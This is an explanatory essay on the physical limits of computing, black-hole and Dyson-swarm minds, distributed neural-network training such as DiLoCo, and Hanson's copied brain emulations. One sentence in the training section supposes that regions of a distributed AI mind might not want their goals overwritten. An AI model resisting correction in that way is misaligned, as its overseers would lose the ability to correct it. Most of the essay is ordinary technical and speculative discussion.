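Lloyd applied the speed limit to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the ultimate laptop. Its energy, mc², is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most

2 × (9 × 10¹⁶) / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

The Bekenstein bound would allow a one-kilogram, one-litre computer about 10⁴² bits, but Lloyd used a much stricter estimate. He calculated that a kilogram's worth of energy, filling the litre as radiation, could have an entropy of about 2 × 10³¹ bits at a temperature of 590 million kelvin. Adding other kinds of particle hardly changes this estimate, since 10,000 times as many kinds would give only ten times the memory.

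To reach these figures, the laptop has to turn all its matter into energy. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Its pressure would be 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals, nearly 200 million times the pressure at which Sandberg expected diamond to fail, so no known material could contain it. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the exact state of the plasma and controls it through every step, although it would look random to an outside observer.

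Errors make this worse, because the laptop can get rid of erroneous bits only by radiating them away. At its temperature, the six faces of a litre cube can emit about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second, so at full speed no more than about one operation in ten billion may go wrong. Radiation at that rate would carry off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun, and would drain the laptop's entire mass-energy in a quarter of a nanosecond unless the energy was replaced just as quickly. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

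He also described a much less extreme version. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, about as fast as chemical bonds allow, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Experimenters have already stored bits on single nuclei, though only a few at a time. Cooling would still be a severe problem, because a litre cube at 300 kelvin radiates only about 28 watts. That is enough to erase 10²² bits a second, so only one operation in 10¹⁸ could erase a bit. Reading out the whole memory through a single channel at 10¹² bits a second would take 300,000 years.

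### Why compression makes a computer more serial

In the ultimate laptop, each bit can flip 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine, and in that time each bit can flip nearly 10¹⁰ times. A long chain of steps, each using the result of the one before, would run better on a smaller machine.

Compressing the laptop doesn't change its energy, so its total speed stays the same. But radiation in a smaller volume has less entropy, so the machine has fewer bits and each one flips more often. Signals also cross the machine sooner. The crossing time shrinks slightly faster than the time per flip, so the delay ratio, which is the first divided by the second, falls. For a ball of radiation, this ratio is proportional to the fourth root of the radius. Making the laptop 10,000 times narrower would therefore reduce its delay ratio only tenfold, while removing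 99.9% of its memory.

Compression has to stop at the radius where the machine becomes a black hole, which for a body that does not rotate is

r = 2GM / c²

A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, about a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the formula for radiation still applied at that size, a signal would take a few thousand times as long to cross the hole as a bit takes to flip. But a black hole has about 25,000 times as much entropy as the formula predicts. The same total number of operations is shared among more bits, so each bit flips more slowly, taking about as long as a signal takes to travel around the hole. Lloyd calls this fully serial computation, because every bit can in effect influence every other during a single step.

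| One kilogram as | Radius | Bits | Operations per second | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | about 5 cm | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| The ultimate laptop | about 5 cm | 2 × 10³¹ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| A black hole | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ m | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 0.2 |

By this measure, the black hole is the most unified machine anyone has proposed. It also has the smallest memory of the three, about five petabytes, which would fit on a rack of ordinary hard drives.

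### Chronos, a computer made of quark matter

The materials of dead stars fall between molecules and black holes in density. White dwarfs contain atomic nuclei packed into a lattice, with electrons moving freely among them. Sandberg suggested encoding bits in the lattice with two isotopes, carbon-12 and carbon-13, which would allow up to 10²⁹ bits per cubic centimetre, some 20 million times the density of molecular storage. The matter in neutron stars is denser still, but much of it is probably a superfluid, which is poorly suited to storing information. Deeper inside, nuclear matter and free quarks might form droplets, rods and sheets, but nobody knows whether these structures would be stable enough to compute with.

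Sandberg nevertheless sketched a quark-matter computer, Chronos, the third of his superobjects. Its builders would collapse a globular cluster, a dense ball of old stars with a mass of 10³⁶ kilograms, and half the mass would end up in a sphere 100 kilometres in radius. Rotation is supposed to support the sphere against gravity. Sandberg gives its speed as 10⁸⁵ operations a second.

The formula for a black hole's radius appears earlier in the same paper. For Chronos it gives

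r = 2 × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (5 × 10³⁵) / (9 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7.4 × 10⁸ m

This is slightly more than the Sun's radius and about 7,400 times the radius of Chronos, which would have become a black hole long before it was finished.

Rotation can't save it. Sandberg's formula for a spinning, uncharged body is

r = m + √(m² − a²)

where m is GM/c², or 3.7 × 10⁸ metres, and a is the angular momentum divided by Mc. The fastest spin that a black hole can have makes a equal to m, which halves the radius to 3.7 × 10⁸ metres, still 3,700 times too large. Chronos could not even spin that fast. If all its mass circled the equator at the speed of light, a would be only 100 kilometres, and the horizon would shrink by about two parts in a hundred million.

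Sandberg also suggested using electric charge to support very heavy structures. Enough charge to balance the gravity of Chronos would produce a field of about 4 × 10²⁵ volts per metre at its surface. That is 30 million times the strength at which empty space starts producing pairs of charged particles, which neutralise the charge.

A much smaller quark-matter computer might be possible. *Engines of Parsimony* notes that a solid sphere's radius must stay above 9/8 of its black-hole radius. At the density of Chronos, 10²⁰ kilograms per cubic metre, this limits the sphere to a radius of 1.2 kilometres and about a third of the Sun's mass. Real neutron stars are less dense and can reach two or three solar masses. Sandberg mentioned that the builders could divide their material among many neutron spheres orbiting one another, which would also be easier to cool. At two solar masses each, Chronos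 would need about 125,000 spheres and would be very spread out.

### Programming a black hole

Because the densest machines would collapse into black holes, Lloyd considered using a black hole as the computer. The programmer would encode the input in the matter that forms the hole, and whatever physics governs the horizon would process it. The hole would then evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation, a faint glow that quantum theory predicts for every black hole, and the programmer would read the answer from correlations among the emitted particles.

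A black hole can work as a computer only if its radiation carries the information out. In Stephen Hawking's original calculation, the radiation is purely thermal and so carries no information, but physicists were still arguing about this when Lloyd wrote. He relied on work in string theory suggesting that a black hole scrambles information without destroying it. His proposal also requires the horizon to be programmable. Almost any quantum system with controllable interactions between its parts can run any program, but nobody has a theory of how to control a horizon.

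A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass. At one kilogram it is about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for 10³² operations on 10¹⁶ bits. By then the hole would have released its whole mass as energy, equivalent to 21 million tonnes of TNT. To compute with it, a programmer would have to crush a kilogram of carefully arranged matter to a trillionth of a proton's width, then catch the particles from the explosion and measure subtle relationships among them. Lloyd said that no known technology could compress matter that far. Using a black hole as a power source is much less demanding, because the energy is useful even if the radiation carries no information.

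A larger black hole lasts longer but takes longer to produce its output. If Chronos's builders used their mistake as a computer, they would wait more than 10⁸⁰ years for the output.

### Farms of small black holes

*Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* (Dvali and Osmanov, 2023) argues that every sufficiently advanced civilisation will eventually compute with black holes. The argument starts from the claim that no object can store more information than a black hole of the same size. Other objects, which Dvali calls saturons, follow the same law as black holes for their maximum entropy, and experimenters might be able to make some from cold atoms. But a saturon with as much capacity as a black hole of its size would collapse into a black hole.

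Black holes can store a lot of information, but reading it is slow. The energy needed to change a bit inside a black hole is extremely small, and in quantum mechanics a small energy difference takes a long time to detect. Dvali and Osmanov calculate that reading a hole takes roughly as long as it takes the hole to lose half its mass to evaporation. This agrees with the physicist Don Page's earlier argument that information starts to emerge only about halfway through evaporation. Merging ten equal holes into one would give ten times their combined memory but make it a thousand times slower to read. Dvali and Osmanov therefore expect civilisations to build farms of many small holes.

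The proposal's main example is a 1,200-tonne black hole that takes one second to read. Making it takes about 10²³ joules, as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a week. Neutrinos from farms of these black holes could reach detectors like IceCube at the South Pole, so the proposal is testable in principle.

Making the hole would be difficult. Stars collapse under their own weight, but Dvali and Osmanov accept that a microscopic hole would probably require violent collisions between particles. The one-second hole has a radius of 1.8 × 10⁻²¹ metres. Particles with wavelengths short enough to fit inside need energies of around 100 teraelectronvolts each. That is not vastly beyond existing accelerators, but about 6 × 10²⁷ of these particles would have to reach the same spot at the same moment.

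A deeper problem is that a black hole stores the most information for its size, but a civilisation may care more about mass or energy. By Lloyd's formula, the one-second hole holds 5.5 × 10²⁸ bits. The same 1,200 tonnes of ordinary matter, with one bit on each nucleus, would hold about 200 times as many and would not explode. A black hole stores more than the same mass of ordinary matter only above about 260,000 tonnes, and at that mass reading it takes nearly five months. A small memory is useful mostly because it shortens signal delays, but shortening them to 10⁻²⁹ seconds helps little when the memory takes a second to read.

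Black-hole computers would also use a lot of energy. Dvali and Osmanov estimate that a civilisation using all of a star's power could run about 7,700 one-second holes each second. Together they would deliver 4 × 10³² bits a second, while a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun could erase about 10⁴⁷. The holes might perform far more operations internally, and Dvali and Osmanov mention that the civilisation could reuse some of the energy by surrounding them with absorbing shields. Even so, black holes would suit only problems that need a lot of processing on very little data.

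According to Centauri Dreams, the physicist Frank Wilczek expects advanced quantum computers to work best where it is cold and dark, the opposite of conditions in a black-hole farm. Designers of present-day quantum computers use low temperatures for the same reason, to control every part precisely. Dvali and Osmanov acknowledge that for current machines, protecting fragile quantum states is far more urgent than saving space or energy. They expect this to change as machines approach the limits of storage, but precise control is much harder with a black hole at 10¹⁷ kelvin.

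### The transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis holds that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser machines, ending in something like a black hole, rather than spreading across space. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* traces part of the hypothesis's background to the cosmologist John Barrow, who observed in 1998 that humans had gained more from controlling small things than large ones.

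*The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) draws an analogy with biology. Embryos vary in many details but develop through predictable stages, and Smart thinks intelligence across the universe does too. In an email to Universe Today, he gave several reasons for settling at a black hole, including its energy, its use as a lens, and the slowing of time near its horizon, which would carry a civilisation quickly into the far future. A few astrophysicists have speculated that civilisations could meet each other this way.

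The hypothesis has to hold for practically every civilisation. A commenter on *An Optimistic Solution to the Fermi Paradox* objected to this kind of explanation on the grounds that any civilisation that chose not to withdraw could still expand into the visible universe, and that life on Earth expands into every niche. Smart would answer that development leaves little choice, since he argues that the most complex networks in history have always moved inwards. But all those examples come from one planet, and Universe Today lists as one of the hypothesis's weaknesses the assumption that life elsewhere follows the same pattern. When a reader suggested that he was mistaking cultural habits for development, Smart replied that older people become more predictable in every culture, which may be true but is weak evidence about civilisations. He concedes that there is "little science today to prove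 or disprove" his wider beliefs about the future of intelligence.

Physics only partly supports Smart's claim, in an abstract quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), that the dense inner realm is "computationally optimal". By Lloyd's figures, compressing a kilogram of matter doesn't raise its maximum computing speed and removes nearly all its memory. Compression does shorten signal delays, but a mind made of many loosely connected parts may hardly need that. Miniaturisation has brought such large gains so far because engineers were still far from the scale of atoms. Going below that scale means giving up the chemical bonds that hold a computer together.

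A civilisation that shrank might still be visible through its waste heat. The astronomer Avi Loeb told Universe Today that even the most advanced civilisation must release some. Smart predicts that astronomers should see signals from each inhabited planet stop as its civilisation shrinks, but no one has observed this.

### A bound and a design

Physical bounds can rule a machine out, but satisfying them does not show that it is possible. Chronos, for example, would be a black hole even though it satisfies two of them. Sandberg claimed 10⁸⁵ operations a second for it, which is well below the Margolus–Levitin limit of 2.7 × 10⁸⁶ for its mass, and its memory is far below the Bekenstein bound.

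Lloyd warned that there was no guarantee of ever reaching his limits, and he said almost nothing about how to build a computer that could reach them. His speed limit assumes a closed system, and *Engines of Parsimony* points out that if a computer is to keep running, power supply and cooling restrict it long before the quantum limit does. A design also needs stable memory and a way to get data in and out.

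Physicists can already make matter that briefly runs close to Lloyd's limits. He calculated that when two heavy nuclei collide in the accelerator at Brookhaven, the fireball has time for about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits before it flies apart. He did not expect these collisions to be used for ordinary computing. The input is the state of the two nuclei, and the output is a spray of particles.

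## One mind spread over long distances

Signals travel shorter distances in dense machines, but a builder who wants more power or easier cooling has to spread the hardware out. Sandberg's limit of about 30,000 kilometres for a human-like mind at normal speed assumes that a signal has a tenth of a second to cross the mind once. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he halved the limit for cases where one part has to send a request to another and wait for the reply. That would reduce it to about 15,000 kilometres, slightly more than the Earth's diameter.

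By the same measure, a mind running at a thousandth of human speed could be 30 million kilometres across, while one running at a thousand times human speed could be only 30 kilometres across. But short delays are not enough to make a mind. The internet of 1999 was plainly not one mind, yet Sandberg gave it a delay ratio of about 3, not far from the brain's value of about 1.

For larger minds, he relied on layers of control like those in the brain. He pointed out that people still experience themselves as one person after surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. But in experiments on such patients, one half of the brain could respond to things that the other half had not seen, and the patient often gave a confident but wrong explanation for the response. A mind can evidently feel unified while its parts lack each other's information,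 so feeling unified is weak evidence that the parts of a very large mind would act together.

### Minds around supermassive black holes

In June 2025 about 25 researchers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss far larger minds, which they called Dyson Minds. These are artificial intelligences that would run on the energy of supermassive black holes, which lie at the centres of galaxies and have millions to billions of times the Sun's mass. Gas spiralling into such a hole heats up and shines. Curtis and colleagues write in the workshop's report that a hole taking in gas about as fast as it can produces around 10³⁸ watts, or 260 billion times the Sun's output.

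Computers orbiting a black hole must be far enough away to stay cool. Around a black hole of a million solar masses that is rapidly drawing in matter, they would have to orbit at about one parsec to stay near 300 kelvin, and light from the centre would take 3.3 years to reach them. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is so dim that about 100 AU would be enough, a distance light travels in 14 hours.

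More generally, the delay grows as the square root of the power, because light from the hole spreads over an area proportional to the square of the distance. A hundred times the power therefore means ten times the delay. Hotter hardware could sit closer to the hole. At 1,000 kelvin, the one-parsec radius shrinks to an eleventh of its length, and the delay from centre to edge falls to three and a half months. A builder could also use a single ring of satellites close to the hole, which would keep delays short but catch only a little of the light.

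The workshop's worked example is a swarm with a radius of one parsec around a black hole of ten million solar masses. A signal takes 6.5 years to cross it. If a human-like mind filled the swarm and used all of it for each tenth of a second of thought, an 80-year human life would take 165 billion years, about 12 times the age of the universe, so a mind of this size has to do nearly all its thinking locally.

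### Fast layers under slow ones

Curtis and colleagues therefore expect one system to think at several speeds. Fast controllers would sit beside the collectors and radiators, a few coordinators would serve each ring of satellites, and a single synchroniser would serve the whole swarm if its builders wanted it to act as one. The table applies this idea to the one-parsec swarm, using illustrative sizes.

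| Layer | Width | Time for light to cross | Crossings while light crosses the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local controller | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Human-speed module | 30,000 km | 0.1 seconds | 2 billion |
| Neighbourhood | 1 AU | 8 minutes | 400,000 |
| Region | 100 AU | 14 hours | 4,100 |
| Whole swarm | 2 parsecs | 6.5 years | 1 |

The report's rule for dividing the work is "map locally, reduce rarely". The terms come from a programming method in which many computers each process a share of the data (map) and then combine their results (reduce). Evolutionary algorithms fit this pattern well. Each region would try many candidate solutions, keep the best and exchange some of them when orbits brought two regions close together. If one region failed, the others would carry on.

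Another candidate is a mixture of experts, a set of specialised models with a gate that sends each problem to a suitable one. The experts could work for long periods without contact, but Curtis and colleagues concede that this is not ideal for a single coherent mind. Evolutionary search is also among the methods that tolerate delay best, and it has a similar drawback. Curtis and colleagues count it as an advantage that distant regions would face different conditions and develop different solutions. But the more the regions differ, the less each can predict what the others will do, and a mind with years of delay between its parts depends on such predictions.

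Satellites at different distances from the hole orbit at different speeds, so their neighbours keep changing. The workshop considered keeping each piece of data in a fixed place while the hardware moved past, with every satellite passing its data to the one behind it. Data that the mind uses together would then stay close together, but the constant copying and error correction would use a large share of the power.

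### Sending data by courier

Urgent messages would travel as light or radio, but the workshop thought that bulk data might travel better as cargo. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most that a noisy link can carry:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

A link with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz and a signal seven times as strong as the noise can carry 3 gigabits a second. A courier on an orbit through the swarm carries its whole load at once but takes far longer to arrive. Curtis and colleagues find the break-even load, I, by setting the time needed to transmit it equal to one orbital period:

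I = 2πC√(R³ / GM)

Here C is the capacity of the link, R the radius of the orbit and M the mass of the black hole. If R is one parsec and M is ten million solar masses, one orbit takes 9.4 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 30,000 years. At 3 gigabits a second, the link would carry 2.8 × 10²¹ bits in that time, or about a third of a zettabyte (one zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). The workshop's round figure of one zettabyte corresponds to a link of 8.6 gigabits a second.

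This is a very small cargo, since a zettabyte would fit into 1.6 cubic centimetres at the density Sandberg quotes for molecular storage. A mind with the power of billions of stars could run much faster radio links, but a courier would still compare well with them. For a link a million times faster, at 3 petabits a second, the break-even load would fill about half a cubic metre.

Couriers could also travel much faster than objects drifting along natural orbits. In 1999, Sandberg suggested sending data as fast-moving pieces of matter, but warned that the energy needed grows steeply near the speed of light. At 1% of light speed, a courier would cover a parsec in 326 years. Accelerating each kilogram to that speed would take 4.5 × 10¹² joules, about the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and something would have to stop the courier at the other end.

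Even so, the fast courier's news would be three centuries old, and the slow one's far older. Couriers would suit archives, or the results of long calculations that stay useful. They can't help the mind agree on what to do next, so the relevant delay for decisions is still light's travel time.

### Coherent or incoherent, engineered or emergent

Curtis and colleagues distinguish coherent Dyson Minds from incoherent ones. An incoherent one is like an ecosystem of minds of different sizes, which sometimes cooperate, sometimes compete, and may share little more than basic communication protocols. They compare it to an ant colony or humanity, which can show collective memory and purpose without being one mind.

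They also distinguish engineered minds, which a civilisation builds deliberately, from emergent minds, which arise through interactions among separate machines. An engineered mind might inherit its builders' motives, but an emergent mind would have its own.

A swarm can be coherent or incoherent whether it was designed or emerged on its own. Engineers could build an incoherent swarm on purpose, and an emergent swarm might become coherent because its satellites already had to coordinate to avoid collisions. A coherent mind could also set aside part of itself for an ecosystem of independent agents.

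The workshop focused mainly on what astronomers might see. An engineered mind might produce regular patterns in its heat or in the light it blocks, whereas an emergent one might look like natural variation. In an incoherent mind, one part might announce its position to the galaxy even if the rest wanted to hide. A useful practical test of coherence is therefore whether a mind can keep a policy that any one of its parts could break.

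### Is there a largest coherent mind?

The workshop's report suggests that coherent minds may have no maximum size, as long as their design can cope with longer and longer delays.

If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, parts of a mind on opposite sides of a cosmic horizon can never exchange another message, which sets an absolute limit on how far one mind can spread. Within the horizon, the limit depends on what distant parts can safely assume about each other between messages.

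Distant parts of a mind can share a goal and still damage the mind if they act without consulting each other. Curtis and colleagues imagine a mind that steers stars into its black hole to make the hole shine more brightly. Suppose that two equally competent regions on opposite sides of the one-parsec swarm both want more power, and each sees a suitable star. One star would be useful, but two at once would overheat the inner satellites. To avoid this, one region would have to consult the other before acting, and a question and its answer take 13 years.

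They can avoid this only if the matter was settled beforehand, for example by a rule that gives one region authority over the supply of stars or a timetable that assigns each region its turn. Each region would also need a way to tell genuine instructions from false ones issued by a rogue part. Finally, the swarm needs an agreed way to change the rules. If the centre announces a change, it has to set the starting date at least 3.3 years ahead so that the whole swarm can switch together. If every region must consent first, sending the proposal, collecting the replies and announcing the result takes 9.8 years.

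A coherent mind of this size therefore needs a fixed core of goals, powers and procedures, like a constitution. Keeping the text intact is fairly easy, since each region can store many copies and correct errors in them. The text would have to outlast the hardware because, according to the workshop, wind and radiation near an active black hole would completely erode unprotected panels in less than a million years.

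Keeping its interpretation intact is much harder. A region that thought a million times faster than a human would experience 6.5 million years while one signal crossed the swarm, more than twice as long as the genus Homo has existed. It would make discoveries that the people who wrote the rules never considered, and another region, with different discoveries, might apply the same words differently. The builders could forbid the regions from learning anything that affects their judgement, but the mind would then waste most of its capacity to think. According to the report, coherence would require extraordinary continuity of purpose over the tens of thousands of years that construction might take.

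A very large coherent mind is plausible if it has a narrow, stable purpose, such as keeping an archive. If the mind keeps learning, its maximum coherent size depends on how much its parts can learn separately before they stop agreeing, and nobody knows how to calculate that. The workshop discussed a proposal for a "Dyson Minds Simulator" that would model hardware, algorithms, power, heat and delays together. The workshop's case for very large coherent minds consists of qualitative arguments and a few numerical estimates.

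### Training one network in several places

Engineers have measured a much simpler version of the same problem by training copies of one neural network in separate data centres. They let each copy learn alone for a while and then synchronise the copies.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At each training step, the computers process some data and calculate a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce the network's errors. In ordinary large-scale training, as *Agora* (2026) describes it, copies of the network exchange gradients at every step and apply the same update, so their weights stay identical. This requires very fast links between the copies, and every copy has to wait for the slowest one.

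Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, relaxed this rule. In their method each site starts from the shared weights θ and trains alone for H steps on its own data, which gives it new weights θₘ. It then reports the total change. If there are M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

The system treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site receives the updated weights and starts again. With eight workers, the method performed as well as synchronising at every step while communicating 500 times less.

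In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues tested how this changes with size by training models with 35 million to 10 billion weights, mostly synchronising every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, compared with synchronising at every step.

| Weights in the model | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites |
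|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Splitting training across sites harms larger models less, and with two sites the largest model did slightly better than under ordinary training. The improvement came from DiLoCo's occasional momentum step rather than from the separation, since DiLoCo on a single site also beat ordinary training. Compared with single-site DiLoCo, two sites made no difference at 10 billion weights and four sites raised the loss by about 0.5%.

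Making up for a small percentage increase in loss can take a lot of extra compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that training across eight sites instead of one takes about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, the factor would be about six, though that is a long extrapolation from eight.

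Other experiments are less favourable to rare synchronisation. In *AutoLoCo*'s (2026) tests, synchronising at every step reached a loss of 2.723, while DiLoCo reached 2.802 with 100 synchronisations over the whole run. AutoLoCo, which adjusts the interval as training proceeds, reached 2.784 with 73. Charles and colleagues had searched extensively for the best settings, which may partly explain why their results were better. Rare synchronisation reduces communication, but it avoids a higher loss only in favourable conditions.

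### How much the links can shrink

Charles and colleagues also tried synchronising as rarely as every 300 steps. Synchronising at every step did worst in this test, but among the other intervals, longer ones raised the loss, though less for larger models. They then simulated how much bandwidth a model with 405 billion weights would need. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, ordinary training needs a link of 324 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo synchronising every 300 steps needs 13.

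Each step of that simulated model takes 26 seconds, so the sites would exchange updates only once every 2 hours and 10 minutes. A radio signal can travel from Earth to Jupiter and back in less than two hours. If the link could carry enough data, a site near Jupiter could take part and spend less than half its time waiting. Nobody has tested whether a model of that size would learn well with such long intervals between updates.

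Real runs have covered shorter distances. Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for models trained the ordinary way.

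Other groups have trained models over the public internet. According to Epoch AI, the computers training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, alternated between working separately for about 38 minutes and synchronising for 7. As of the end of 2025, the largest internet training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models.

The models have since grown, at least in number of weights. Import AI (2025) reported a method for training models with more than 100 billion weights over slow links, and put the earlier frontier of distributed training at 10 to 30 billion. 0G, the company behind the method, gives the size as 107 billion weights and describes the method as a general training framework rather than a finished model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) presents a finished model with 72 billion weights, which volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. It is broadly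 competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports an early training run of a model with 100 billion weights, which ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

Developers with enough money can also keep distant sites in step without any of these methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would synchronise after every step of about five seconds, in less than 250 milliseconds. The signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel, and sending the data would take most of the remaining time. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. With unlimited bandwidth, the sites could form a ring of 50,000 kilometres, longer than the Earth's equator, and still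 synchronise in 250 milliseconds. The main obstacle on Earth is therefore bandwidth, and a developer can buy more of it. A mind spread between stars would instead be limited by signal delay, which money cannot reduce.

### Carrying on without the others

A large machine has a reason to synchronise its parts less tightly even if they are close together, because some of them will always be broken. If each chip fails once a year, a machine with 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds on average, so it would do little work if every failure stopped the whole system.

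*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) applies the CAP theorem, a result about databases, to distributed training. The theorem implies that when the connection between two machines fails, they can either keep answering requests or guarantee that their answers agree, but not both. Ordinary training keeps the machines in agreement even if they have to stop and wait, while Decoupled DiLoCo lets them keep working even if their weights differ. No site waits for another. Once enough sites have reported, a central program combines their updates, counting sites that have processed more data more heavily. A site that returns after a failure picks up the current weights. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, 16 loosely linked groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single tightly linked group that could shrink when chips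 failed.

Like the disconnected databases, the regions of a mind light-years across must choose between acting without being sure that they agree and waiting to find out, but they always face this choice, and the wait lasts years. *Decoupled DiLoCo* still depends on a central program to restore agreement. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact global synchronisation with partial mixing, which keeps disagreement low but doesn't remove it. Partial mixing is closer to what a very large swarm could do, with each region mainly adjusting to its neighbours.

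How much disagreement builds up depends on the kind of error. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites training a tiny network of 22,000 weights over imperfect links. When a central hub sent out rounded updates but applied the unrounded ones to its own copy, the copies drifted apart. The loss was 1.8% too high after 40 rounds and 86% too high after 640. When the hub rounded its own update in the same way, every copy had the same rounding error and the excess loss disappeared.

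Random errors were harder to deal with because they differed from site to site. They raised the loss by 29% after 640 rounds, but resynchronising the sites exactly every ten rounds reduced the increase to about 1%. In a language model with 70 million weights, an error rate of one in a hundred did no visible harm in most of the bits sent over the link, but a rate of one in a million ended the run if it affected the bits that set the scale of whole blocks of numbers.

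These results support the idea of a fixed core. Distant parts can exchange most of their knowledge in approximate form, as long as a small amount of critical information arrives exactly and any errors common to all parts remain common to all of them. The results also show that a disagreement too small to notice at first can ruin the system later.

### Why training is easier than thinking

Distributed training is an easy test of a spread-out mind, mainly because the sites don't have to set their own goals. The developer gives every site the same measure of error, which local learning can't change, and each synchronisation overwrites the site's local version of the model. The regions of a Dyson Mind would have to preserve their goals themselves, and might not want to be overwritten.

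The results of training also combine unusually well. Two sites can usually average their useful changes to the weights, because both started from the same weights and changed them only a little. Averaging doesn't work for plans, such as when one region wants to send a star into the black hole and another wants to leave it alone.

Training also does not have to keep up with events. The data sit in storage, so a late update makes training somewhat less efficient but misses no opportunity. Even the parts of training that involve acting tolerate some delay. Epoch AI notes that when a model learns from its own attempts at a task, developers often generate those attempts with a version two to five steps out of date. But a mind that has to dodge debris or negotiate with a rival must keep up with events, and so must a team of AI agents working on a live system.

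Orion-100B's developers split the model into 16 successive stages on separate machines instead of giving each machine a full copy. During training, the text is known in advance, so many pieces can pass through the stages at once and keep them all busy. But when a finished model writes, it must produce each word or part of a word before it can start on the next. If each of the 16 hops took 50 milliseconds, the model would produce one word or part of a word about every 0.8 seconds, however fast its chips were. It could write thousands of texts at once, but each would come out slowly.

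A one-parsec swarm could in principle learn by a method like DiLoCo. The run in *AutoLoCo* synchronised 100 times, which would take about 650 years if each synchronisation needed a round trip between the swarm's centre and its edge. But at 26 seconds a step, each region would take nearly 8 million steps between synchronisations, about 26,000 times the longest interval that Charles and colleagues tried.

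## Clans of copied minds and fully automated firms

An employer whose workers were software could train one worker, copy it a million times, pause the copies when work ran short, restore any of them to an earlier state and run some faster than others. No copy would be cleverer than the original, but the workforce might still become a collective superintelligence, or a speed superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and it could do so on ordinary hardware in one building. The harder questions are whether the copies would act as one agent and how they would divide the work.

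### Ems, clans and spurs

The economist Robin Hanson calls brain emulations "ems". In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he assumes that they become cheap and uses standard theories from physics, computer science and economics to work out how they would live. He expects them to take over most jobs and the economy to double every few weeks.

Hanson told Gizmodo that ems could run at different speeds to suit different tasks, and that an employer could train one good lawyer and make a billion copies. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he told John Horgan that most ems would descend from the few hundred most productive humans, because employers would choose whom to copy. The copies of one person would form a clan. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects employers to copy successful teams whole and to copy individuals at their most productive age, around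 50 subjective years.

Some copies would be "spurs", made to do a single task. In Reason's account, a spur might last a couple of subjective hours and then end. A review by Computational Complexity (2016) instead describes spurs that work for as little as a few minutes and then have a long retirement at a slow speed, which is cheap to run.

A clan whose spurs accepted deletion could undercut one whose spurs insisted on retiring, unless retired spurs ran at much less than a thousandth of full speed. If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, and savings double every month along with the economy, a fund worth about one hour of full-speed running would keep an em going at a thousandth of that speed indefinitely. Each calendar year would feel like nine hours to the em. This fund is small, but it would add about 50% to the cost of a spur that works for only two hours.

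The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thought that Hanson had underestimated this kind of selection. Hanson often argues that ems would do whatever humans typically do in the same situation. Caplan expected employers to copy the most docile, robot-like people rather than typical ones, and a population descended from those people might behave very differently.

### Superorganisms

Carl Shulman had already taken the argument from selection further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims, and gave an argument without equations for expecting such groups to dominate.

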